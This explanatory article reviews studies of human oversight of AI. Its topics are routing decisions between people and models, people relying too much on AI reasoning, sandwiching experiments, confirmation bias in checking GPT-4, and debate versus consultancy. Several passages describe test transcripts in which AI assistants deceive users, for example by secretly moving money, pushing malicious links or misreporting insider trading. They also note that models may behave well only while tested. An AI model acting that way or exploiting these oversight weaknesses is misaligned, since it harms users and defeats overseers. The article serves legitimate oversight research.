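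Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers next tried to help people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was helping, so it wasn't obvious that this would work. One group worked unaided and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output, with about 72 people in each group. The table shows results for individuals on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

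| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% | Worse |
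| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Opposing arguments for each verdict | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy more when the AI was right, but lowered it by about as much when the AI was wrong.

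A likely reason is that the AI's reasoning supports its verdict. The verdict was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, and each time the reasoning made it look well supported. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could point to the right answer even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. People who saw only quotations also had to reach a verdict themselves.

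A wrong verdict shown on its own didn't cause a statistically significant loss. Jain and colleagues conclude that people overrely on a verdict when something else accompanies it, such as reasoning or a confidence figure. That conclusion is fragile, because the loss with a verdict and a confidence figure was barely significant (p = 0.042), and some other groups came close to significance.

People who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence did worse on the AI's errors than unaided people, even though that confidence was fairly well calibrated and never above 62% on these sentences. Neither the low confidence nor the interface's repeated warnings that the AI could be wrong stopped people from following it. In a follow-up, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% right. Unaided people did better on the AI's errors with the bonus, but people who saw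 the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still overrelied on it.

To get enough verdicts for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

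These figures are for an AI working with a small panel, which is more expensive than a pair. Adding one unaided person from the ten-group experiment would have raised the AI's overall accuracy by about 1 point, and adding one person with the evidence would have raised it by nearly 2.

Even at 91.3% accuracy, roughly 168 verdicts were wrong, and the AI had reached about 125 of them on its own. Better help for evaluators can't fix those 125 or so, because the router never sends them to a person. A test of the routed system that leaves them out will miss most of the errors.

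### Why help became harmful with practice

In a later round, the same pool of people had become better fact-checkers. Individuals working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. The quoted evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

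The AI was still right on 60.5% of those sentences, but the people now made fewer mistakes for it to correct and had more right answers to lose. Suppose someone adopts the AI's verdict on a random 30% of the sentences. If they would be right 67.3% of the time alone, their accuracy falls to 65.3%. If they would be right 74.1% of the time alone, it falls to 70.0%, which happens to be the accuracy in the experiment. Real people don't choose at random, but the example shows how the same habit can lower a better evaluator's accuracy by twice as much.

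Routing still worked in this round, reaching 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with evidence. But over the course of one project, an interface that had been harmless overall became harmful because people got better at the task. Any measurement of the pair, including its calibration, would also have gone out of date.

We don't know whether calibration changed. People rated their confidence after each verdict on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but Jain and colleagues didn't use these ratings in their analysis. The ratings might show whether people felt more certain after reading a wrong verdict with persuasive reasons, which is important for oversight.

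### The same approach on harder and more varied tasks

Rishub Jain also led two later projects that tried this approach more widely. For *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, researchers collected 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, facts, long stories, logic puzzles and deception by AI. They left one set out of the routing test because the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to recalibrate the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and tested the routers on the other 952.

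GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the people's majority vote got 49.9%. The best router got 69.3%, about four more right answers out of 952 than GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect router would have added 8.9 points instead of 0.4. But the AI's low confidence didn't identify those items. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident within each task type, the majority human answer was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's answer 37.7%. Most questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, unlike the doubtful sentences in the fact-checking experiment.

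In the deception tasks, people and the AI read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, for example by secretly moving money while doing a routine job. The researchers computed GPT-5-mini's confidence in 39 ways, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance (AUROC about 0.5). Recalibration could reduce the expected calibration error from about 0.25 to about 0.05, but it couldn't make the scores useful to a router.

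Deception is also where a good router could have helped most. In one set of transcripts, people and the AI made few of the same mistakes. People caught attempts at social manipulation, such as steering a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links disguised as educational material.

### Two kinds of help that backfired

The same project tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. One kind, top-2 assistance, showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individuals' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the gain was on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On the questions it got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted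 one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

With subtask delegation, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to a person. It then combined the answers into a final one. This seemed to help with questions that require looking up several facts in turn and with questions about long stories, but the tests used only 20 and 16 questions, respectively.

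On deception, all 17 final answers were wrong, although the questions were yes-or-no and guessing would have got about half of them right. In one transcript, a tutoring assistant tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In such cases, the AI was confident about nearly all of the subtasks, so its confidence gave no sign that they missed the original question, and people had almost nothing to answer.

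In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried improved versions of both methods. To find tasks on which neither people nor AI came close to perfect, they reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept those that had reliable reference answers and on which a screening model scored below 70%. This left 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering deception, unsafe instructions to household robots, cultural knowledge and other subjects. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

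Unaided people got 62.5% of the items right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so routing every item to whichever would get it right would have reached 78.0%. This potential gain looks larger than it would be in general because the study left out several otherwise suitable benchmarks on which models already scored about 95%.

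People also complemented Sonnet better than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets. The two models tended to fail on the same items. This is a good argument for keeping people involved in oversight after an AI overtakes them, as long as their mistakes still differ from the AI's.

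With the AI's help, they made more of the same ones. Some people chose from up to three candidate answers by Sonnet, shown in random order with short reasons and no confidence figures. Others worked through subtasks from Gemini, with its high-confidence answers already filled in.

| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| People's overall accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
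| People's overall accuracy, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where that model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed when people had assistance, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. For Sonnet, the share of items they corrected fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which lowers the accuracy a perfect router could reach from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

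Agreement between people and Sonnet also became weaker evidence of a correct answer. Without help, they were both right or both wrong on about 72% of items, and both right on 69% of those. With help, these figures were about 82% and 66%. An evaluator who grows more confident whenever the AI agrees would therefore do so more often, even though agreement is less likely to mean they are right.

The comparisons between assisted and unaided people are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies and can't show that people were assigned to them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The wrong answers in the table also come from each model working alone, not from the advice people saw. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. Still, people made fewer corrections with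 each model, and the fact-checking experiment found similar overreliance on verdicts that came with reasons.

Two results suggest how the help misled people. On a set of transcripts about lying by AI, when Sonnet favoured a wrong answer but another candidate answer was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so its explanations presumably persuaded them. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

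In one transcript, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that the tips had played a part. The reference answer was that the message wasn't deceptive. Three unaided people agreed, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers all called the message deceptive, but with confidence of only 50%, 25% and 50%. They deferred to the AI despite their doubts. Accuracy scores alone would record only the three mistakes. If confidence were scored too, a company could see the doubts and send the case for a second look.

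Gemini's subtasks had the opposite effect. People who used them reported higher confidence, so a router that picked the more confident party chose them more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than when people were unaided, although that difference could be due to chance. Help that raises confidence without improving answers can thus mislead the evaluator and cause a router to rely on the evaluator too often.

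### Why routing worked for fact-checking

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, recalibration method, and human and AI partners. For each, they used whichever routing rule did best on the test items. This inflates the routers' scores, but on average they were still 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

This comparison is demanding because the better source could be the person on one dataset and the AI on another. Across all the test items, the best router between Sonnet and unaided people did beat both. The table compares this result with those of the other two studies, using the majority or most common answer from unaided people.

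| Study | Test items | People alone | AI alone | Best routing | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | – |
| *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The gains are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest, at 1.6, 0.4 and about 1 point. The fact-checking result is the only one in which the researchers chose the threshold and measured the gain on the same items. In that study, unlike the others, the AI's low confidence reliably identified cases that people could judge better than it could. The AI had learned one task, and its confidence meant much the same thing from one sentence to the next. People could also look things up for themselves, so a sentence that was hard for the AI wasn't necessarily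 hard for them.

Neither condition held consistently on the mixed tasks. Shi and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the three people was less predictive, at 0.64, so a router had only mediocre evidence of when either the models or the people were right.

Recalibrating the scores didn't solve this. It lowered expected calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09 when all the datasets were pooled, but the error within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. The adjustment fitted only the average across tasks, so a router working on a single task would face the larger error. The usual adjustments also change confidence scores without changing their order, so they can't make a score detect errors if it didn't before.

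The studies also differed in the form of help, and only the fact-checking experiments gave people the AI's evidence without its conclusions. Shi and colleagues consider this a promising place to start. Separating evidence from conclusions may be harder for deception, where the evidence is the conversation itself and choosing which passages to highlight already means judging what looks suspicious.

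### What to measure in a routed pair

A router changes which cases people see, so testing evaluators on a random sample of outputs would give the wrong calibration figure. In the fact-checking study, the human majority vote was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those the router would send to people. A panel that learned to be 81% confident on the full set would be almost ten points overconfident on the routed cases. The test should use the cases that reach people in practice, and someone should also check a sample of the cases the AI decides alone.

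Results should be reported separately for the outputs the AI misjudged. Sonnet's candidate answers changed people's overall accuracy by less than a percentage point but cut their accuracy by 16 points where Sonnet was wrong. If people's average confidence had stayed the same, an overall calibration score could have shown no change. Splitting the results this way requires reference answers. It also requires a fixed set of AI answers, so that a change in the AI isn't mistaken for a change in the people.

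Comparisons between assisted and unaided evaluators also need the same number of people per item. Shi and colleagues found that one unaided group had about seven answers per question because it included leftover data from before they built their rating platform, while the assisted groups had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, and this alone had reversed the apparent effect of the AI's help. On another dataset, their software had discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from people using Gemini's subtasks, whose interface controlled the format. This accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit. Both mistakes changed the results by more than the one-point gains that routing studies are trying to detect.

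## What happened when non-experts supervised a model that knew more than they did?

Routing works when people can judge some cases better than the AI. Someone supervising a very capable model may find few such cases, and will have to decide what to believe about work they couldn't have done themselves. Sandwiching experiments recreate this situation by giving people a task they know little about and a model that knows more.

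When Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, her main example was health advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical writing, but it was trained only to continue text plausibly, so it might answer like a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. A user without medical training would struggle to tell the difference.

The name comes from the model's place between people who know less about the task and experts who know more. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task well without help from the experts. For example, people who can't code might try to train a coding model, and software engineers would then compare it with one they had trained themselves. If the non-experts wrongly believe they have succeeded, the engineers find out before anyone relies on the model.

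Bowman and colleagues describe this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The goal is a method people can use correctly on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

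Calibration matters because the inner loop ends when the non-experts feel sure. If they are overconfident, they stop too early, and once a model surpasses every expert, nobody in the outer loop can catch the mistake.

Cotra's case for sandwiching depends on an extrapolation. If the same techniques let people with different levels of skill match more skilled people in several fields, she saw no particular reason they would fail once a model became slightly more capable than the best experts. The extrapolation is weakest for a model that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Cotra accepted that her proposed projects weren't designed to address this problem, but thought researchers might come across milder forms of such deception in time to study them.

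### Ten people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, with two simplifications. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant trained to be helpful, and it was far weaker than today's systems.

The researchers used two sets of four-option questions. Most MMLU questions come from practice exams for students and professionals, and many need specialist knowledge. The QuALITY questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

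Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, stating their confidence each time. This order biased the comparison against the model, because anything people learned along the way could only raise their unassisted scores.

The researchers left out one person from each group of five. Without help, these two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Both had beaten the model, so they weren't the non-experts that a sandwiching experiment requires. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them made it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

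The table gives accuracy and calibration error for everyone else. The calibration errors are unweighted averages over the five confidence levels.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Four people's pooled answer, no model | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
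| Model with five solved examples | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Model reasoning in writing (best of 20 attempts) | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Four people's pooled answer, with model | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People with the model were about ten points more accurate than the model at its best, and 18 to 28 points more accurate than people alone. This is impressive because most human-AI pairs are no more accurate than the better of the two alone. Calibration did not improve consistently. When individuals had the model, their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points on MMLU but fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY.

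### Confidence rose faster than accuracy

The two tasks look less different once we compare people's average confidence with their accuracy.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, person alone | 54% | 57% | 3 points underconfident |
| MMLU, person with model | 80% | 75% | 5 points overconfident |
| QuALITY, person alone | 38% | 49% | 11 points underconfident |
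| QuALITY, person with model | 75% | 77% | 2 points underconfident |

On both tasks, the model raised people's confidence by eight or nine points more than it raised their accuracy. People had started out very underconfident on QuALITY, so the extra confidence brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. On MMLU, where the two had roughly matched at the start, the model made people overconfident. The lower calibration error on QuALITY is therefore weak evidence that the model helped people judge how certain to be.

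It may still have helped, because on QuALITY people could check what the model told them. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask for a quotation containing the answer. Others searched the story for names or objects that the model had mentioned. On MMLU, they had no text to search and no web access, so they asked the model about each option separately and restarted the conversation to see whether its answer changed. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. With only two tasks, we can't tell how much of the difference in calibration came from being able to check and how much from people's starting point.

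Pooling four people's answers made them more accurate but worse calibrated. The researchers multiplied the probabilities that the four people gave each option and chose the option with the highest product. If the group's confidence is calculated from these products, four people who were each 60% confident in the same option would be 99% confident as a group. That would be right if they had reached their answers independently, but all four had been talking to the same model.

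The group reached maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of them. On QuALITY, it reached maximum confidence on 89 of the 100 questions and was right on 88% of them. These maximum-confidence answers included about 16 of its 22 mistakes on MMLU and 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, so checking only the less certain answers would have missed about three-quarters of the errors.

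Bowman and colleagues don't think their method is good enough for high-stakes use. Participants accepted some false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to challenge them. The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the right answer after each question, so they never had to work out whether their method was reliable. This feedback seems to have taught them little, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

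### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, so the gain in accuracy may not have come from skilful questioning. They reanalysed the conversations from the experiment. On MMLU, people did best when they sent the model no messages, and they sent an average of 4.5 before right answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. The difference was larger in a repeat with a stronger model (3.6 messages against 5.8).

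The number of messages doesn't prove this, because people would naturally ask more about harder questions even if asking helped. But a calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose each person knew 43% of the MMLU answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would be right 57% of the time, as participants were without the model. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would reach 76%, close to the 75% that participants reached with the model.

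With that strategy, the person never checks the model's work, and the benefit shrinks as the model improves. If the model were right 95% of the time, both on questions the person knew and on those they didn't, the pair would be right 97% of the time. If the model were already right on every question the person knew, the pair would do no better than the model alone.

The strategy can't explain the QuALITY results, because nobody knew the answers to questions about a story they hadn't read. The number of messages also made no difference to accuracy on QuALITY. These results are therefore better evidence that people can use a model to check its own claims, at least when they have the source text.

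### The model's own score as a baseline

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any oversight method with deference, or accepting whatever the model says. Bowman's participants did better than deference would have, but they had knowledge the model lacked. For a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose two-option questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

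Each of 192 people recruited online got four questions and could chat with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so always accepting it would have scored 75%. People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, which was still significantly less often than the model alone. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting. They were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model, while those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse.

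Recchia and colleagues had told participants that the model was usually right, taught them the questioning techniques from the 2022 experiment, and offered some of them a bonus for good questioning strategies. Participants still did no better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers. Even when they said before the chat that they were doing more than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, so trusting themselves over the model on those questions would have made them less accurate.

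In 72 cases, someone finished with the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its answers to different questions. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

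The probabilities people gave were better than their accuracy suggests. Their Brier scores were 0.376 for those who read the arguments and 0.329 for those who only chatted with the model. These are probably on Brier's original scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.5. On the 0-to-1 scale, people who were right 73% of the time could score as badly as 0.376 only by being far more confident when wrong than when right. On the original scale, someone who accepted every answer from the model with 75% confidence would have scored 0.375. People who only chatted with the model seem to have beaten that score, even though they made more mistakes than the model, because their probabilities carried useful information about which answers were doubtful.

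Simple deference is also an awkward baseline for calibration, because someone who accepts every answer with 75% confidence would have zero calibration error here without catching any mistakes. A fairer comparison includes how often each approach catches the model's errors. Simple deference catches none, and people who read both arguments caught them more often than people who only chatted. A human-AI pair that is only as accurate as the model could still be useful if it catches serious errors, even if it also rejects some good answers.

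### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the chat experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, Lojban and the two kinds of law. For each question, people gave a probability for each of the two options, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

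Half of them also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| Research alone | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions, then research | 73% |

The suggested questions made no significant difference overall, and neither assisted group did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers. People who did their own research without GPT-4 were about as accurate as it was, so combining the two should have helped if they tended to fail on different questions. Two of the ten people who worked without GPT-4 got 88% and 90% of the questions right, higher than any of the 106 who saw its answers. But two others got only 50% and 58%, and with scores this varied, ten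 people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers held people back.

More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching the question. This happened even when GPT-4 was wrong.

It can be reasonable to become surer of a wrong answer. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 80%, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong, and someone who finds one should drop to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers would then fall from 75% to 66%. Weighing the evidence correctly can therefore make a person surer of many individual wrong answers, but it can't explain why the participants became surer of wrong answers on average.

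The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated the absence of a contradiction as strong support. In a case where the AI was wrong, one wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Lack of expertise probably contributed too, since someone who doesn't understand the law of evidence may read a contradiction without recognising it. GPT-4's suggested questions weren't much help. On the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

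People's research gave them some ability to tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones, but not enough to make them doubt the wrong ones. Between their first and final estimates, they moved towards GPT-4's answer in both cases, though the increase in odds was about twice as large when the answer was right.

If a company approves outputs above some level of confidence, more checking could therefore let more errors through. An evaluator who was 85% sure that a faulty output was correct might be 95% sure after 20 minutes of fruitless searching, and approve it. Final accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this problem, but a test that includes known faulty outputs would if it asked evaluators for their confidence both before and after the research.

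Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to prevent misplaced confidence. The last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer on most of the questions, and they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The suggested questions slightly lowered accuracy among the first 67 participants but not among these 39. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the later group was smaller and had different instructions as well as different pay.

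Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions, in subjects that were difficult for the evaluators, so they don't conclude that scalable oversight can't work. Confirmation bias might be weaker with expert evaluators, easier checks or better methods. When they published, though, they knew of no public test in which people using an oversight method had done better than people who simply read a leading model's case for its chosen answer.

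In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people did better when they saw the AI's quoted evidence without its verdict. In the GPT-4 experiment, everyone who received the suggested questions had already read GPT-4's answer. Hiding the answer until they had finished their research might have protected them from confirmation bias, and would be worth testing. But evaluators often can't avoid seeing the output they are judging, and even when they can, they may guess what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human intentions. That person may already lean towards believing the model because it is usually accurate.

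### Stronger models, and AI in the non-expert's place

No one appears to have repeated Bowman and colleagues' calibration measurements with people and a current model. Newer sandwiching studies mostly measure things other than calibration, and many have no human participants.

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts could get a model to write a professional specification for a website. The study used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system splits the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. Later questions take earlier answers into account.

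The score was the share of the user's intended requirements that appeared in the finished document.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The tree worked best with all three models. With GPT-5, ordinary conversation did slightly better than no conversation, but with the other two models it did worse. Talking to a model for longer therefore doesn't reliably give the user more control over it, and the form of the questions seems to matter more.

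In the 37 main test cases, however, an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert, and a different model scored the documents in place of an expert. One human non-expert completed ten cases with GPT-5, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions.

Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure whether users knew how good the result was. Even the best documents left out about a third of what the user wanted. Someone who had answered dozens of detailed questions might well assume that the document covered everything. One participant said the system allowed "detailed and in-depth control," but we can't tell from this whether they noticed what was missing. The researchers warn that the system could amplify an early misunderstanding, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work. They could easily add a calibration test by asking users how likely the document is to meet each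 of their requirements.

A weaker AI can serve as the non-expert, a setup sometimes called artificial sandwiching. Researchers can run thousands of trials in a day, and the weak model doesn't get better at the task between conditions unless they train it. The setup is a sensible way to discard bad methods before paying people to try them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses it to test which methods help a weaker judge reward a stronger model's answers correctly.

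Experiments that use a weak model in place of the human can't measure the calibration of a human-AI pair. Language models show confirmation bias too, but there is no reason to expect it to be as strong as a person's or to appear in the same situations. A weak model also doesn't get tired or become more trusting because the last 50 answers looked fine. The simulated user in the website study had the full list of requirements from the start, whereas real users often discover what they want as they go.

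There are also no published results from real use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. The paper also reports finding nothing on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. By comparison, each person in the GPT-4 experiment spent about 16 hours researching 48 answers.

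## Does hearing two sides argue make judges better calibrated?

In the GPT-4 experiment, people looked for flaws in the model's answers, often found none, and became more confident in wrong answers. In debate, a second AI that knows as much as the first looks for the flaws.

In a typical debate, two AIs (usually copies of one model) are each assigned a different answer to the same question, and only one answer is right. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's, then reply to each other over several rounds. In some versions, the evaluator, whom debate researchers call the judge, can ask questions. At the end, the judge picks an answer and states a confidence. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI, with debaters earning reward for convincing the judge. Debate should favour honesty if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

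In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues without an opponent for an answer that researchers have assigned to it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so it is wrong only as often as the model is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people using AI typically review one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy. Since the model also chooses that answer, open consultancy is the closest of these protocols to ordinary use.

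An opponent could make the judge's confidence more accurate, as well as the verdict, because a claim that survives an expert's attack is better evidence than one nobody attacked. Suppose an adviser can find a plausible supporting quotation for 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A judge who starts out 50% confident in an answer and sees such a quotation should become only 58% confident. Suppose also that an opponent can rebut 70% of the misleading quotations and 10% of the sound ones. The judge's confidence should then rise to 80% if the opponent doesn't rebut the quotation and fall to 16% if the opponent does. A judge who tends to feel about 80% sure after reading a plausible quotation would therefore be badly overconfident when hearing only the adviser, but about right in a debate where the quotation goes unrebutted.

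Hearing both sides could also make judges worse calibrated. They may become overconfident because they feel they have heard everything worth hearing, or a skilled debater on the wrong side may rebut sound arguments.

### Human experts and a penalty for overconfidence

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) measured judges' calibration directly in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used difficult questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset of long reading passages that Bowman and colleagues also used. The experts could read the story, while the judges saw only the experts' arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them students on New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions.

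After each round, judges stated a probability for each of the two answers and chose whether to continue. Their score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability they gave the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1. Giving the right answer 90% scores about −0.15 before the penalty for extra rounds, and giving it only 10% scores −3.3. The logarithm makes honest reporting the best strategy, and the penalty discourages judges from prolonging a session until the experts have revealed most of the story. Judges earned the same hourly pay whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked their averages.

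| | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Debates between human experts made judges more accurate and better calibrated, but debates between GPT-4 models made no detectable difference to accuracy and hardly any to calibration. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were easy to spot.

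Small samples inflate ECE, but the difference in sample size explains little of the gap between 0.17 and 0.11. If perfectly calibrated judges had spread their confidence evenly over five bins, chance alone would have given an ECE of about 0.07 with 96 sessions and 0.06 with 154. A bigger concern is that the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates had started, and the participants changed over that period. The judges also saw the right answer after every session, which people evaluating a very capable model usually won't see.

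Overconfidence lowered the judges' average scores. In human consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than if they had said 50% every time and stopped at once. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of the −1.24, so the rest comes from mistakes made with high confidence. Stating 74% every time and stopping at once would have scored −0.83. Even in human debate, judges scored about −0.76 without that penalty, while stating 84% every time would have scored −0.63.

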